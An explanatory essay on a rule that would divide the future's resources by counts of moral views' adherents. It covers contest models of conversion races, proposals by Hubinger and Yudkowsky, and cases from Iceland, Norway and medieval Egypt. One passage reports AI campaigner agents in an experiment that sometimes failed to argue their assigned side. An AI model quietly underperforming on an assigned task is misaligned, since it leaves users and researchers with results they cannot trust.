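# Persuasion and conversion races when shares of the future follow numbers of adherents

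## What does it mean to divide the future by counting adherents?

Advanced AI may let people use far more energy, matter and space than they do now, including the resources of other stars and galaxies. People disagree about what to use these resources for. One proposal is to give each moral view a share in proportion to its number of adherents. A view here is a moral outlook or value system that implies some way of using resources, and an adherent is a person who counts as holding that view when the shares become fixed.

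Under the headcount rule, a view with n adherents out of N people receives the fraction n/N of the future's resources, whatever its merits and however strongly its adherents believe it. Suppose 100 people have 1,000 galaxies to divide. Fifty want settled worlds where human beings live much as they do now, only better. Thirty want the greatest possible amount of happiness, in whatever kind of mind can feel it. Twenty want to leave most of the cosmos alone. The three views then receive 500, 300 and 200 galaxies. Because a view gains resources whenever it gains an adherent, its supporters have a reason to seek converts.

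Great wealth may not end the quarrel over the future. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives several reasons. A person's desire for comfort is satisfied fairly quickly, but some desires grow with the means to satisfy them. Someone who wants as many happy beings as possible, or who simply collects galaxies, has as much use for the thousandth galaxy as for the first. People also agree less about ultimate aims than they appear to, since nearly everybody favours health and wealth, which help with almost any aim. Once technology can build lives to order, the life with the most pleasure may look nothing like the life with the most satisfied preferences. Forethought doesn't expect reflection to close the gap, because people who start with similar views may end up far apart after reflecting for long enough.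 This is conjecture, but the headcount rule is worth discussing even if only some people go on wanting incompatible things on a very large scale.

Trade could soften the conflict. In one of Forethought's examples, people with common-sense values take the Milky Way, and total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, take every other galaxy within reach. Both groups get nearly everything they want. But people can only trade what they already hold. If two groups each want as much as possible for incompatible purposes, they have little to offer each other, so their initial shares mostly determine the outcome.

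### Counting people and weighing beliefs

Philosophers have worked out a proportional rule in more detail for a much smaller problem, how one person should act when unsure which moral theory is correct. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine Jane, who intends to give away her fortune and is undecided between two theories. One implies that she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, the other that she should support local soup kitchens. Their intuition is that Jane should split the money according to her credence in each theory, meaning the probability she assigns to its being correct. Under this rule, called credence weighting, if she has x% credence in a theory, x% of her resources go where that theory recommends.

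A proportional split is less obviously right than it sounds. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes a banker with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours future generations. Suppose each theory values a dollar for its preferred cause at 5 and a dollar for the other at 1. If $h of every $100 goes to health, the expected value across both theories is 260 + 0.8h, which is 308 for a 60/40 split and 340 if health gets everything. A banker who maximises expected value therefore gives everything to health, as does one who simply follows the likelier theory. Lloyd defends the 60/40 split against both rules, largely by appealing to the intuition that splitting is right.

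Credence weighting divides resources in proportion to a decision-maker's confidence in each theory, while the headcount rule divides them in proportion to each theory's number of adherents, so the two can give very different results. Suppose 100 people all share the banker's doubts. If each counts as an adherent of the theory he or she finds likelier, the headcount rule gives global health 100% and future generations nothing, while credence weighting, applied by any one of them, gives 60% and 40%. The headcount rule ignores doubt unless one person can be divided among several theories. Under credence weighting, the number of people who hold a view doesn't matter, so a decision-maker with 90% credence in the view of the twenty people who want to leave the cosmos alone would give it 90% of the galaxies, and the other eighty people would have no say.

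The two rules also direct persuasion at different people. Under credence weighting, converting the decision-maker is still worth a great deal, but converting anyone else helps only to the extent that the decision-maker treats other people's opinions as evidence.

Proportional shares, whichever quantity sets them, can also be wasted on projects that cancel each other out. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the case of a donor with equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong. If the donor gives half the money to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the effects cancel. Yet mosquito nets for children at risk of malaria would do some good according to both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore propose treating the theories as bargainers who can reach a deal. Groups with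 shares of the cosmos would run the same risk of waste, on top of whatever they had already spent on winning the shares.

### Hubinger's four options

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger has considered how humanity should divide its resources if the transition to advanced AI goes well. His first answer is to ask a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, provided that it reliably shares good aims. He also discusses alternatives, because how people expect resources to be divided later affects how they behave now.

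The capitalist option divides future resources in proportion to what people already control, especially AI systems. Hubinger objects that the owners may do nothing good with them, and that anyone who expects this rule has a reason to seize control of AI systems instead of working to make them safe. The egalitarian option divides resources equally among all humans now alive. The sovereign option gives everything to well-intentioned AI systems, which use it wherever it does the most good, without favouring people who already exist. Hubinger finds this close to ideal, but it gives nobody a reason to behave better today, and living people might refuse to agree to it. The last option rewards people in proportion to the social value they created, as judged in hindsight. Hubinger thinks it gives the best incentives, though people who once did great good might use the reward badly. He leans towards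 some mixture of the sovereign option and rewarding past good.

Even that last option can reward bad behaviour, as one commenter pointed out. Suppose a developer can act alone, with a 10% chance of saving the world and a 90% chance of destroying it, or stand aside and let somebody else try with a 15% chance of success. Everyone should want the developer to stand aside. But nobody can punish the developer if the world is destroyed, so a selfish developer who cares enough about the prize will act anyway. People can change their behaviour to benefit from any rule they can foresee, including the headcount rule.

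The egalitarian option leads to the headcount rule. If each person receives an equal share of resources and devotes it to his or her own view, each view receives resources in proportion to its adherents. Hubinger objects that this option makes the present generation into oligarchs over everyone who comes later, and that it creates "weird incentives" to spread one's ideals as widely as possible and to create as many people as possible who share them.

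A commenter defended equal division on both counts. The commenter argued that people alive now will naturally pursue what they value, and that a utilitarian who wants to provide for future generations should use their own share to do so. The commenter also argued that too little time remains before the transition for a race to matter much, and that if it did matter, people could agree on a cooperative strategy to avoid the waste.

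The argument that time is too short is a good reply to worries about breeding, since children take years to grow up and hold views, but a weaker one to worries about persuasion, which can take an afternoon. It also assumes that the count happens at the transition itself. The count could come decades later, when there could be much faster ways to persuade people and perhaps to copy them. The argument that rivals will reach an agreement is different because it assumes that the incentive is real and that rivals will restrain themselves anyway.

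Hubinger returned to the subject in *evhub's shortform*, arguing that keeping capitalism after the transition would be catastrophic, in part because competition would drive out owners who spend on anything except acquiring more. One commenter proposed dividing "intergalactic property rights" equally among, say, every human alive in 2023, then letting ordinary markets operate. The commenter guessed that this would achieve a fifth or a tenth of the value of the best possible arrangement, and did not think that loss was clearly catastrophic.

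### Coherent extrapolated volition

The sovereign option resembles an older and more detailed proposal in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and only where the wishes of these better-informed people agree. The procedure extrapolates each person's wishes from who they are now. It is not a majority vote, since a weak and confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10%.

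One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to give people alive today no motive to "fight over the initial dynamic", the procedure the AI starts with. To argue for this, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are about to build a superintelligence and are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give an atheist in their position. The atheist would ignore "Obey the Qur'an". The best advice he might accept is to act on what he would want if he knew more and thought longer, and to include the wishes of everyone else in the world, extrapolated in the same way. The programmers still worry, since only about a quarter of the world is Muslim. So they ask that people's wishes be extrapolated far enough that, they expect, everyone would see the truth of Islam.

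That last step matters for the headcount rule because people who are sure of their view should expect others to adopt it once they are better informed, so they have no need to convert anybody beforehand. This argument holds only if people's conclusions after long reflection don't depend on where they began. Forethought expects that they will, in which case a convert won today changes the result. It adds that some people may agree to reflect only within limits, such as never questioning their religion. Extrapolation would probably weaken the incentive to convert people, especially by trickery that a better-informed person would see through, but it does much less to weaken the incentive to create new adherents.

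The procedure still needs a list of people to start from. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on a reference site about AI alignment, gives every living human equal weight. Its defence is mostly practical: "everyone now alive" is a simple group that people can agree on without a "slap-fight" over who rules the world, and the dead will not complain about being excluded. A commenter there listed people who could each argue for a different rule: a rich woman who wants weight to follow present influence, a traditionalist who wants to include all humans who have ever lived, and a mother of many children who wants to include future generations. The commenter added that equal weights would sharply cut the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved, which is a poor way to win their cooperation. This seems right as a prediction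 about bargaining, since a handful of governments and companies could easily agree on a lopsided division of their own. Equal weights are still the simplest rule to state and to check, which is an advantage when the alternative is a fight over details.

### How a count can change

Supporters of a view can raise its share under the headcount rule in at least five ways. They can persuade people, pay them to join, or force them to. They can add new supporters by having children and raising them in the view or, if minds ever run on computers, by making copies of themselves. They can also remove rivals by killing them, driving them out, or getting them excluded from the count.

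Persuasion, payment and force move people from one view to another without changing the total number of people. Births and copies add to the total, so they can lower every other view's share without changing anyone's mind. If the twenty people who want to leave the cosmos alone raise 25 children who agree with them, they become 45 out of 125, and their share rises from 20% to 36%. Removing one view's adherents shrinks the total, so every other view's share rises, including those of views that had no part in the removal. A view can also grow without anyone planning it. Forethought notes that people who care about the distant future may save more and have more children than others, and so become a larger part of the population without persuading or coercing anybody.

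How well these methods work depends on how often adherents are counted. With a single count, people need to hold the view only on the count date, so a bribe or threat needs to work only until then. With repeated counts, a view's supporters must keep their converts, but they can also use the resources they gain from one count to win more converts before the next. Some arrangements that look like a single count work like repeated ones. If a one-off division gives individuals galaxies as private property, someone who changes views ten years later brings their galaxies to the new view, so missionaries have as much reason to seek converts as they did before the division.

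It also matters whether the count covers the views people profess or the views they sincerely hold. A census form can record only professed views, and people can be bribed or frightened into professing a view. Counting sincere views would require some way to tell whether people mean what they say, and even then, a view first professed under pressure may later become sincere. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons today disapprove of polygamy, presumably sincerely.

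## Why does a headcount rule reward winning converts?

### What one convert is worth

Suppose there are R resources to divide and N people in the count. Under the headcount rule, a view with n adherents receives nR/N. If one person converts to it from a rival view, it receives (n + 1)R/N, which is R/N more than before, and the rival loses the same amount. This amount, the prize per adherent, is the same for large and small views and doesn't depend on why the person converted.

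In the earlier example, 100 people divide 1,000 galaxies, so each convert adds 10 galaxies to their new group's share. Fifty settlers want settled worlds, thirty utilitarians want the most happiness, and twenty conservationists want to leave most of the cosmos alone. If one settler becomes a conservationist, the settlers' share falls from 500 galaxies to 490 and the conservationists' share rises from 200 to 210. The settlers therefore have as much reason to keep that person as the conservationists have to win them over.

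The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 200 trillion stars, according to Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013). If eight billion people divided those stars equally, each convert would add 25,000 stars to their new group's share.

Recruiting someone from outside the count brings in less, because it also raises N. The gain is R(N − n)/(N(N + 1)). The twenty conservationists would gain 7.9 galaxies from such a recruit and the fifty settlers only 5.0, since about half of the newcomer's share would come from other settlers. Groups with many adherents therefore gain more by converting their rivals' adherents than by recruiting new people. Converts who convert others are worth more than the basic prize. If each convert brings in half a person on average, one convert eventually adds two adherents in total (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), worth 20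 galaxies.

### Two views compete for the undecided

Economists often use the Tullock contest, a model named after the economist Gordon Tullock, to answer questions such as how much rivals will spend on winning people. In 1967 Tullock argued that firms use up most of a monopoly's profits in the struggle to obtain it. *An Introduction to Contests*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of Alexander Graham Bell, who faced 600 lawsuits over the telephone patent.

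In a Tullock contest, each rival's chance of winning equals its fraction of the total spending, and nobody gets the money back. Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives the example of two political parties that advertise to win an election. The same formula can also give each rival's share of a divided prize, which suits a contest over many people whom either side could persuade.

Suppose the settlers and the utilitarians are competing for 20 undecided people. Let one unit be the value of one adherent's share, so the undecided people are worth V = 20. If the settlers spend x and the utilitarians spend y, the settlers win 20x/(x + y), for a net gain of 20x/(x + y) − x. An extra unit of spending brings them 20y/(x + y)², so they should spend more until this falls to 1. The utilitarians face the same problem with x and y reversed. Both conditions hold only if x = y = V/4 = 5.

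Spending 5 each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing its own spending alone. A side that cut its spending from 5 to 4 would save 1 but lose people worth 1.11. A side that raised it to 6 would spend 1 more but gain people worth only 0.91. Low spending doesn't last, because the other side's best reply is to spend more. If the utilitarians spent 1, the settlers' best reply would be 3.5. The utilitarians' best reply to that would be 4.9, and the settlers would then go to 5.0.

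Each side wins 10 of the 20 people, just as it would have if nobody had campaigned and the undecided had split evenly. But the two sides together spent 10, half of what they were competing for.

With k equal rivals, each spends V(k − 1)/k² and together they spend V(k − 1)/k. If V is 20, four rivals spend 3.75 each, or 15 in total, and each wins people worth 5, for a net gain of 1.25. Ten rivals spend 18 in total. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that when rivals spend one after another, a small number of them is enough to waste nearly the whole prize, although two equal rivals waste the same amount whether they spend at the same time or in turn.

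How much the groups spend depends on how decisive a spending advantage is. In the basic formula, spending twice as much as a rival wins twice as many people. If it won only about 1.4 times as many, the settlers and utilitarians would spend 5 in total instead of 10. If it won four times as many, they would on average use up the entire prize. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives this result for contests at least that decisive.

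The basic model also implies that rivals waste the same fraction of a large prize as of a small one, which may not hold in practice. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyses contests in which luck affects who wins and each extra bit of effort is harder to supply than the last. In these contests, the wasted fraction grows with the prize, so rivals would waste an especially large fraction when competing for galaxies.

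### When one side is keener or more persuasive

Real rivals rarely value the undecided people's shares equally. If the utilitarians value them at 80 and the settlers at 20, then in equilibrium the utilitarians spend 12.8 and the settlers 3.2, so the utilitarians win 80% of the undecided. When there are two rivals and their spending is equally effective, each wins a fraction equal to its own valuation divided by the sum of both.

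A race that is wasteful overall can still benefit one side. The utilitarians end up with 64 − 12.8 = 51.2, more than the 40 they would have had from an even split without a race, while the settlers end up with 4 − 3.2 = 0.8 instead of 10. Corchón shows that the keener of two rivals gains from the contest if it values the prize more than 1 + √2 (about 2.4) times as much as the other does.

An advantage in persuasion has a similar effect. Suppose both sides value the prize at 20, but each unit the utilitarians spend is as effective as three units spent by the settlers. Both sides then spend 3.75, and the utilitarians win 75% of the undecided. After subtracting their spending, the utilitarians gain 11.25, again more than an even split would have given them, and the settlers gain 1.25. Total spending is 7.5, less than the 10 that equal rivals spend, because the settlers have little hope of catching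 up and the utilitarians little need to pull further ahead.

Weak competitors may not take part. Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation*, work out the equilibrium for any number of rivals who differ in their costs and in how much they value the prize. If the settlers and the utilitarians both value the undecided at 20, and the conservationists value them at 10 or less, the conservationists do best to spend nothing. They then win no converts, even though some of the undecided might have liked their view.

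People can be keen to persuade others, and good at it, without being right. Truth might still help, and *Persuasion as a Contest* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2009) offers a way to think about how much. It derives Tullock's formula from the reasoning of a listener who hears evidence from two sides and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, without considering who produced the evidence or why. Even the side that is right must use resources to find and present evidence.

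Skaperdas and Vaidya's later *Contested Persuasion* adds a number, between one half and one, that measures how much easier it is to produce evidence for the truth. At one half, truth gives no advantage. Suppose the number is 0.6, the listeners start out neutral, and evidence is proportional to spending. The side that is right then wins 60% of listeners when both sides spend the same, but a third when the other side spends three times as much. If the other side spends nine times as much, the number has to be 0.9 for the side that is right to win half the listeners.

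Truth mattered more in experiments with AI agents. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, gave two campaigners equal budgets to argue for and against eight claims, some false, some contested and some well supported. The audience was a network of AI agents that read one another's opinions and revised their own. After Nasim and Fay allowed for changes that happened without any campaign, opinion tended to move toward the evidence, whichever campaigner was arguing for it. But the campaigners were AI agents too, and they sometimes failed to argue for their assigned side when the evidence was against it, which may partly explain why opinion followed the evidence.

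It is also unclear what would count as evidence on whether to fill a galaxy with happy minds or leave it empty. Skaperdas and Vaidya allow "truth" to mean closeness to what the listener already prefers. On that reading, the views with the advantage are those people can adopt while changing their minds very little.

### Why views that always want more push harder

A valuation in the contest is the amount of present wealth that people would give up for the prize, so it depends both on how much they want galaxies and on what else they could do with the money. A settler who already expects plenty of room for settled worlds may prefer to spend money on family, comfort or relieving poverty today. A utilitarian who cares equally about every possible happy being, and thinks most of them could live in distant galaxies, may see no better use for the money than winning another convert.

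The gap widens as shares grow, as Forethought's distinction between desires implies. Suppose the settlers would be fully satisfied with 400 galaxies. Since they expect 500, they could lose ten adherents without minding, and they have no reason to campaign. The utilitarians value their 301st galaxy as much as their first, so they go on recruiting. But if the settlers fell to 400 galaxies, any further loss would leave them with less than they want, and they might start to fight hard.

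Some people might try even harder to win converts. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, so that one brain made from all available matter is worth four times as much as one made from half of it. For such a person, each additional convert is worth more than the last. Tomasik expects these views to be rare.

A conversion also matters more to a group that dislikes its rival's plans. Converting a settler gains conservationists ten untouched galaxies. If they think settlement is actively harmful, and not just a missed opportunity, the conversion also prevents ten galaxies' worth of harm. They would then do best to seek converts among the people whose plans they most oppose, provided those people are no harder to persuade.

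### When budgets run out

With V = 20, each side had enough to spend the 5 that the model recommends. But the prize may be much larger than anything rivals can spend before the count date, since they would be competing for galaxies with the wealth of one planet. Suppose the undecided are worth V = 1,000 to each side, but the utilitarians have only 9 to spend and the settlers only 1. Without these limits, each side would spend 250. Even after both have spent everything, an extra unit of spending would win converts worth about 10 to the utilitarians or 90 to the settlers, so neither side has a reason to hold anything back. The utilitarians therefore win 90% of the undecided and the settlers 10%, in proportion to their budgets.

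In this case, the two sides waste only 1% of the prize, but that is everything they had. They might otherwise have used it to relieve poverty or make the transition to advanced AI safer.

A headcount rule can thus shift towards dividing the future by wealth, although each person still counts once. This happens only when the prize is large compared with budgets. If the undecided were worth only 20, sides with budgets of 90 and 10 would each spend 5 and split the undecided evenly. Extra wealth also stops helping at some point. With V = 1,000 and a rival who has 1, the utilitarians would spend about 31 even if they owned 100, and would win about 97% of the undecided.

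*Marketing resource allocation in duopolies over social networks* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about individual opinions. In its model of two firms competing for customers, a person keeps their original opinion if both firms spend very little on them. If both spend heavily, the person's final opinion depends only on the ratio of the two firms' spending.

Repeated counts would let wealth and adherents reinforce each other. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite the economist Joseph Stiglitz's account of a cycle in which money buys political influence and influence brings in more money. In the basic contest, if everyone is open to persuasion, budgets of 9 and 1 produce shares of 90% and 10%, so the next round starts from the same ratio and the richer side's lead doesn't grow. But if spending twice as much as a rival wins four times as many people, the first round splits them 81 to 1, and the poorer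 side enters the second with only about 1% of the total budget.

### Stubborn believers, backlash and resistance

Many people will not change their moral outlook in response to any campaign. Suppose 40 people are firmly committed to each of two views and 20 are undecided, with budgets still at 9 and 1 and a prize large enough that both sides spend everything. The richer side ends with 58 adherents and the poorer with 42. If only ten people on each side were committed and the other 80 were undecided, the result would be 82 to 18. How much a headcount rule favours the richer side therefore depends mainly on how many people a campaign can persuade.

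Stubborn people can also influence everyone else. *Optimal Investment Strategies for Competing Camps in a Social Network* (2017) cites a result by Ben-Ameur, Bianchi and Jakubowicz about models in which people keep adjusting their opinions after contact with others. If a few people never change their minds, the opinions of the whole network eventually depend only on those few. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) applies such a model to real social networks with tens of thousands of users, and finds that stubborn agents can noticeably shift a large population by targeting a small number of people. If opinions spread this way, supporters of a view may gain more from a few tireless missionaries than from many lukewarm converts.

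Skaperdas and Vaidya report a finding by the economist Roger Congleton that evenly matched groups tend to spend less on persuading someone with firm ideological beliefs when the groups treat those beliefs as fixed. They may spend more if they can also try to change the beliefs. This second case seems closer to a conversion race, where rivals aim to change beliefs.

People may also resist being recruited by anyone. The model can include this by treating staying undecided as a third option with a fixed pull, as if someone had spent money on it. With V = 20 and a pull of 5, the settlers and utilitarians spend about 4.3 each instead of 5, and about 7 of the 20 people join neither side. Moderate resistance therefore protects many people but reduces spending only a little. Both sides stop campaigning only when the pull reaches 20, the value of the whole prize.

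Backlash would reduce the waste more. In the Tullock formula, extra spending always wins more people, but real audiences can tire of a campaign and turn against it. If each side started to lose people once it spent more than 2, both would stop at 2 and the waste would fall from 10 to 4. But backlash would also make it worthwhile to provoke anger at a rival, and the model covers spending on sabotage as well as on advertising.

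Another simplification is that each view has a single budget. Its supporters actually decide individually whether to contribute, and each would like the others to pay. Corchón reviews work on this problem, including the economist Mancur Olson's conjecture that large groups therefore make less total effort than small ones. But when all the supporters value victory equally, and each finds further contributions increasingly costly, members of the larger group give less each, though they give more in total. For example, if the cost to each person rises with the square of the contribution, a view with four times as many supporters spends twice as much and wins two thirds of the undecided. Reluctance to contribute may make the race less wasteful, but the larger group still has an advantage.

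The contest may not settle down, either. Nasim and Fay let their campaigners spend early, late or steadily. On the topic they tested, whichever schedules the two sides chose, at least one side would have done better by switching.

Finally, the model counts all spending as waste, which overstates the loss in some cases. Money that supporters pay directly to converts is not lost, since the converts can use it. A campaign may also teach people something true or help them think through their own values. The figure of one half applies best to campaigns that leave nobody better informed, such as rival advertisements that cancel each other out.

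### What other rules reward

Every rule for dividing the future gives people a reason to pursue whatever it measures. Credence weighting measures the decision-maker's confidence in each view. Raising that confidence by one percentage point redirects 1% of all resources, as much as converting 80 million of the world's eight billion people would under the headcount rule. If the total prize is the same, equal rivals could waste just as much on persuading that one person, since Skaperdas and Vaidya derive the contest formula for a single decision-maker who weighs evidence from both sides. A careful decision-maker might be better than the average person at recognising a good argument, and could ask who had paid for it. But one person's mistakes would affect how all resources are divided, and anyone willing to use bribes or threats would know whom to target.

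Majority rule concentrates the reward for winning converts at a threshold. If a majority of the 100 people could decide what happens to all 1,000 galaxies, a view would gain control of them all with its 51st supporter, and further supporters would only make that majority safer. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority support and can pay to change public opinion. Because the elite may want a different policy later, it tends to move opinion towards an even split, where a small push is enough to reverse the majority. If two opposed elites alternate in power, each also has a reason to build a majority too large for the other to overturn cheaply. Under the headcount rule, no single convert is as decisive as the 51st supporter is under majority rule, but there is also no threshold at which a view's supporters have won and can stop recruiting.

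Division by power rewards seizing power, which is one of Hubinger's objections to the capitalist option. Tomasik argues that rivals who compromise instead of fighting will divide things roughly according to each side's chance of winning, whatever people think is fair. Both sides then have a reason to acquire weapons, money and advanced AI before they negotiate. Tullock's formula applies to armies as well as to advertising, and if a small military advantage is decisive, the rivals can use up resources worth as much as the prize. A race for converts would usually be less destructive. But a group strong enough to win by force has little reason to accept a headcount that gives it less than it could take, unless something else binds it to the rule.

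## What happened when money or seats followed counts of believers?

Governments have applied the headcount rule on a small scale. Some pay religious groups for each member, and British India reserved political seats for religious communities. Medieval Egypt taxed people according to their religion, so converts themselves received the reward for converting. These rewards are tiny compared with a share of the future, but court judgments, tax records and censuses show what people did to get them.

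### A tax refund for joining a religion

Iceland funds religious groups through its income tax. Each taxpayer over 16 pays a portion, known as parish fees, to the recognised religious body they belong to. If they belong to none, the state keeps the money. According to the South China Morning Post, the fee was worth about US$80 a year per taxpayer in late 2015, when almost three quarters of the population belonged to the Lutheran state church.

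Zuism, an Icelandic movement that takes its gods from ancient Sumer, had four members when it gained recognition in 2013. It attracted few others and was in danger of losing that recognition, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Zuism Timeline*, a scholarly profile. In 2015 new leaders took over and promised to refund members' fees. More than 3,100 people, almost 1% of Iceland's population, joined within two weeks.

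Few of the people who joined Zuism seem to have changed their beliefs. The profile describes little ritual beyond some singing of Sumerian poems, and Zuism's website gave its main objective as ending the legal privileges of religious organisations. A politician, Stefán Bogi Sveinsson, complained that people had joined either for the money or as a protest, and wanted the state to remove Zuism from its register. The group's spokesman, who called himself agnostic, replied, "how do you measure belief?" (Jefferson Public Radio, 2015).

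It is hard to separate the appeal of the money from the appeal of the protest. Zuism had hardly any members for five years and grew only when it offered the refund, so the offer clearly mattered. But the refund was small, and the tax authorities soon announced that they would tax it as income, according to Iceland Monitor's *Icelanders flocking to the Zuist religion* (2015). Most Icelanders also favoured separating church and state, so the offer may have attracted members partly by publicising a popular cause.

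Nearly every taxpayer in Iceland could have claimed the same refund by joining the Zuists, but the great majority did not. Some were presumably loyal to the national church, and others may have doubted that the money would arrive or not thought $80 worth filling in a form for. The Zuists also gave away the whole fee. A group would do that only if it wanted members for some other reason or if rivals were bidding for the same people, since competition would push all of them towards refunding the full amount.

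The rule has stayed in place since the episode. Iceland raised the payment in 2023, according to the US State Department's *2023 Report on International Religious Freedom*.

### Members who never joined

Norway's 1969 law on religious communities gave each registered community a yearly state grant for every member, at a rate that depended on the budget of the Lutheran Church of Norway. Municipalities paid grants too. The Catholic diocese of Oslo, which covers southern Norway, lost a long legal fight over how it had counted its members. Most of the account below comes from the appeal court's judgment, Borgarting lagmannsrett (2019).

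From about 2005, some parishes telephoned people whose names suggested they came from a Catholic country, asked whether they were Catholic, and registered those who said yes. According to the district court (Oslo tingrett, 2017), the state accepted that these members counted towards the grant. But staff also began to register people whose names they found in the telephone directory and other public records, without calling them.

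The practice continued until the autumn of 2014, despite several warnings. In 2011 the bishop of Tromsø learned that four newly registered members were not Catholics. In 2012 a Baptist congregation in Stavanger found three of its members on the Catholic register. Norway's Catholic bishops decided in February 2013 to write to the people concerned and ask them to object if they were not Catholic, but nobody carried out the decision.

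The diocese claimed grants for 59,874 members in 2010 and for 120,755 in 2014. According to News in English's *Catholic Church appeals reimbursement claim*, the Church added 65,500 people to its register in those years, 56,500 of them by disputed methods. But much of the growth was real. As workers moved to Norway from Poland and Lithuania, the immigrant population from those two countries rose from almost 60,000 in 2010 to more than 125,000 in 2015. If about 85% of the newcomers were Catholic, as in Poland, they would have added some 55,000 Catholics, close to the 61,000 members that the diocese added to its claims. The comparison is rough because some of the newcomers lived outside the diocese.

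In the winter of 2014–15, the diocese finally asked people whether they were members. It wrote to about 65,500 of them and set up a call centre with 37 staff to chase those who did not reply. By March 2015, about 85% of the people contacted had confirmed their membership, 6,828 in the diocese had denied it, and many others had not answered. The replies suggest that most of the names belonged to Catholics, though saying yes to a caller from the Church is weak evidence of active faith. By the end of 2018, under rules that required consent, the diocese had 143,768 registered members, more than it had ever claimed in the disputed years.

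The state demanded 40.6 million kroner back for 2011 to 2014. The diocese accepted that it had received about 9.7 million too much, based on who confirmed or denied membership when asked. So most of the difference concerns people who were willing to count as Catholics but had not said so at the time. The court upheld the larger sum, but noted that the diocese could have kept much of the money if it had contacted people first. In a separate criminal case, another court fined the diocese 2 million kroner for grossly negligent fraud. AgenSIR's *Norway* reported that this court cleared the former treasurer.

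Local authorities had paid about as much as the state, according to The Tablet (2019). When the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal, *Catholics must pay for fraud* (News in English, 2019) put the total bill at around 100 million kroner.

The staff skipped a telephone call that would usually have produced a valid member because each member brought in little money and took work to register. For 2015 the authorities accepted 28,935 fewer members than the diocese had claimed and cut its state grant by about 14 million kroner, or roughly 480 kroner per member. To count immigrants who already believed, the diocese had to find them and collect their identity numbers. In 2010 it had complained that it was spending most of its resources on getting numbers for members it already knew about, when it needed to look for newcomers.

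The two sides also disagreed about what makes someone a member. Under Church law, a baptised Pole who moves to Oslo is already a Catholic and belongs to the local parish without signing anything. The Norwegian state wanted evidence that the person had agreed to join. The bishop of Tromsø, whose diocese had used the same method, concluded that the Church had been wrong to claim money for people without knowing whether they were Catholic, even if 85% of them turned out to be. A headcount of moral views would raise the same disagreement about people who grew up with a view and have never said whether they still hold it.

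Until 2005, Norway estimated how many members the national churches of the other Nordic countries had in Norway. For the Church of Sweden, officials multiplied the number of Swedish citizens living in Norway by the percentage of Swedes who belonged to the church, so the church gained nothing by signing up one more Swede in Oslo. The Catholic diocese asked for the same treatment, but the state refused. A random survey could estimate support for moral views in a similar way. It would remove the reward for padding a membership list, but groups could still gain by persuading enough people to shift the percentages.

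Some Norwegian groups have padded their lists simply for the money. In the early 1990s Oslo's city council paid the local branch of the Workers' Youth League, the Labour Party's youth wing, nearly 300 kroner for each new member. Membership cost 30 kroner a year, so the branch could invent a member, pay the fee itself and still make a profit. It obtained 648,000 kroner unlawfully between 1992 and 1994, and four former officers received prison sentences for fraud, one of which was suspended.

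Norway has also tried to use its grants to protect people who leave a religion. It refused to fund Jehovah's Witnesses, arguing that their practice of shunning former members violates the right to withdraw freely. The state lost the case in April 2026, according to the Supreme Court of Norway's *Decisions to deny Jehovah’s Witnesses state funding and registration were invalid* (2026). Paying groups by membership gives them a reason to make leaving difficult, but it can hardly explain the shunning, because Witnesses also shun former members in countries that pay them nothing.

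### A tax that ended with conversion

When Arab armies conquered Egypt in 641, almost everyone there was a Copt, a member of Egypt's own Christian church. The new rulers charged every free adult Coptic man a yearly poll tax, and a man who converted to Islam stopped paying it. The tax lasted until 1856, by which time Copts made up about 7% of the population.

Converts to Islam had to declare their new faith before the Arab authorities, take an Arabic name and become clients of an Arab patron, according to Broadstreet's *Identity Taxation*. The penalty for leaving Islam was death, and converts' children were Muslims by law.

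The economic historian Mohamed Saleh has tested whether the tax caused conversions. The tax fell most heavily on the poor. From about 750, poor men paid one dinar a year, men of middle income two and rich men four. Over the next two centuries, this took about 8 to 10% of low and middle earners' annual wages, but a negligible fraction of a rich man's income. If the tax drove conversion, poor Copts should have been more likely to convert than rich ones, leaving the remaining Copts richer on average than the Muslims around them.

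The surviving records fit this prediction. Saleh found 402 workers in papyri from 641 to 969 and inferred their religion from their names. About 22% of the Copts had white-collar jobs, mostly as scribes, accountants and tax collectors, compared with 15% of the Muslims. In samples from the censuses of 1848 and 1868, 33% of employed Coptic men had white-collar jobs, compared with 14% of employed Muslim men. Saleh thinks the gap lasted because each community kept its apprenticeships and schools largely to itself.

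He also found that villages in districts with an above-average early poll tax were 15 percentage points less likely to have a church or monastery in 1200, and 38 points less likely in 1500. In the nineteenth century, people from those districts were 16 points less likely to be Copts, and the gap between Copts and Muslims in white-collar work was 10 points wider there.

High taxes and conversion might have had a common cause, so Saleh repeated the analysis using each district's distance from 'Arish, the first Egyptian town the Arabs captured. Arabs tended to settle in districts closer to it, and he argues that they collected the tax more strictly where they settled. The results were similar. But Arab neighbours could have encouraged conversion in other ways, such as through friendship or business, so this test can't fully isolate the tax's effect. Records of tax payments also survive from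 only four early districts, which cover 11 of the 76 districts in the later censuses. Saleh acknowledges that with so few districts the results may look more certain than they are.

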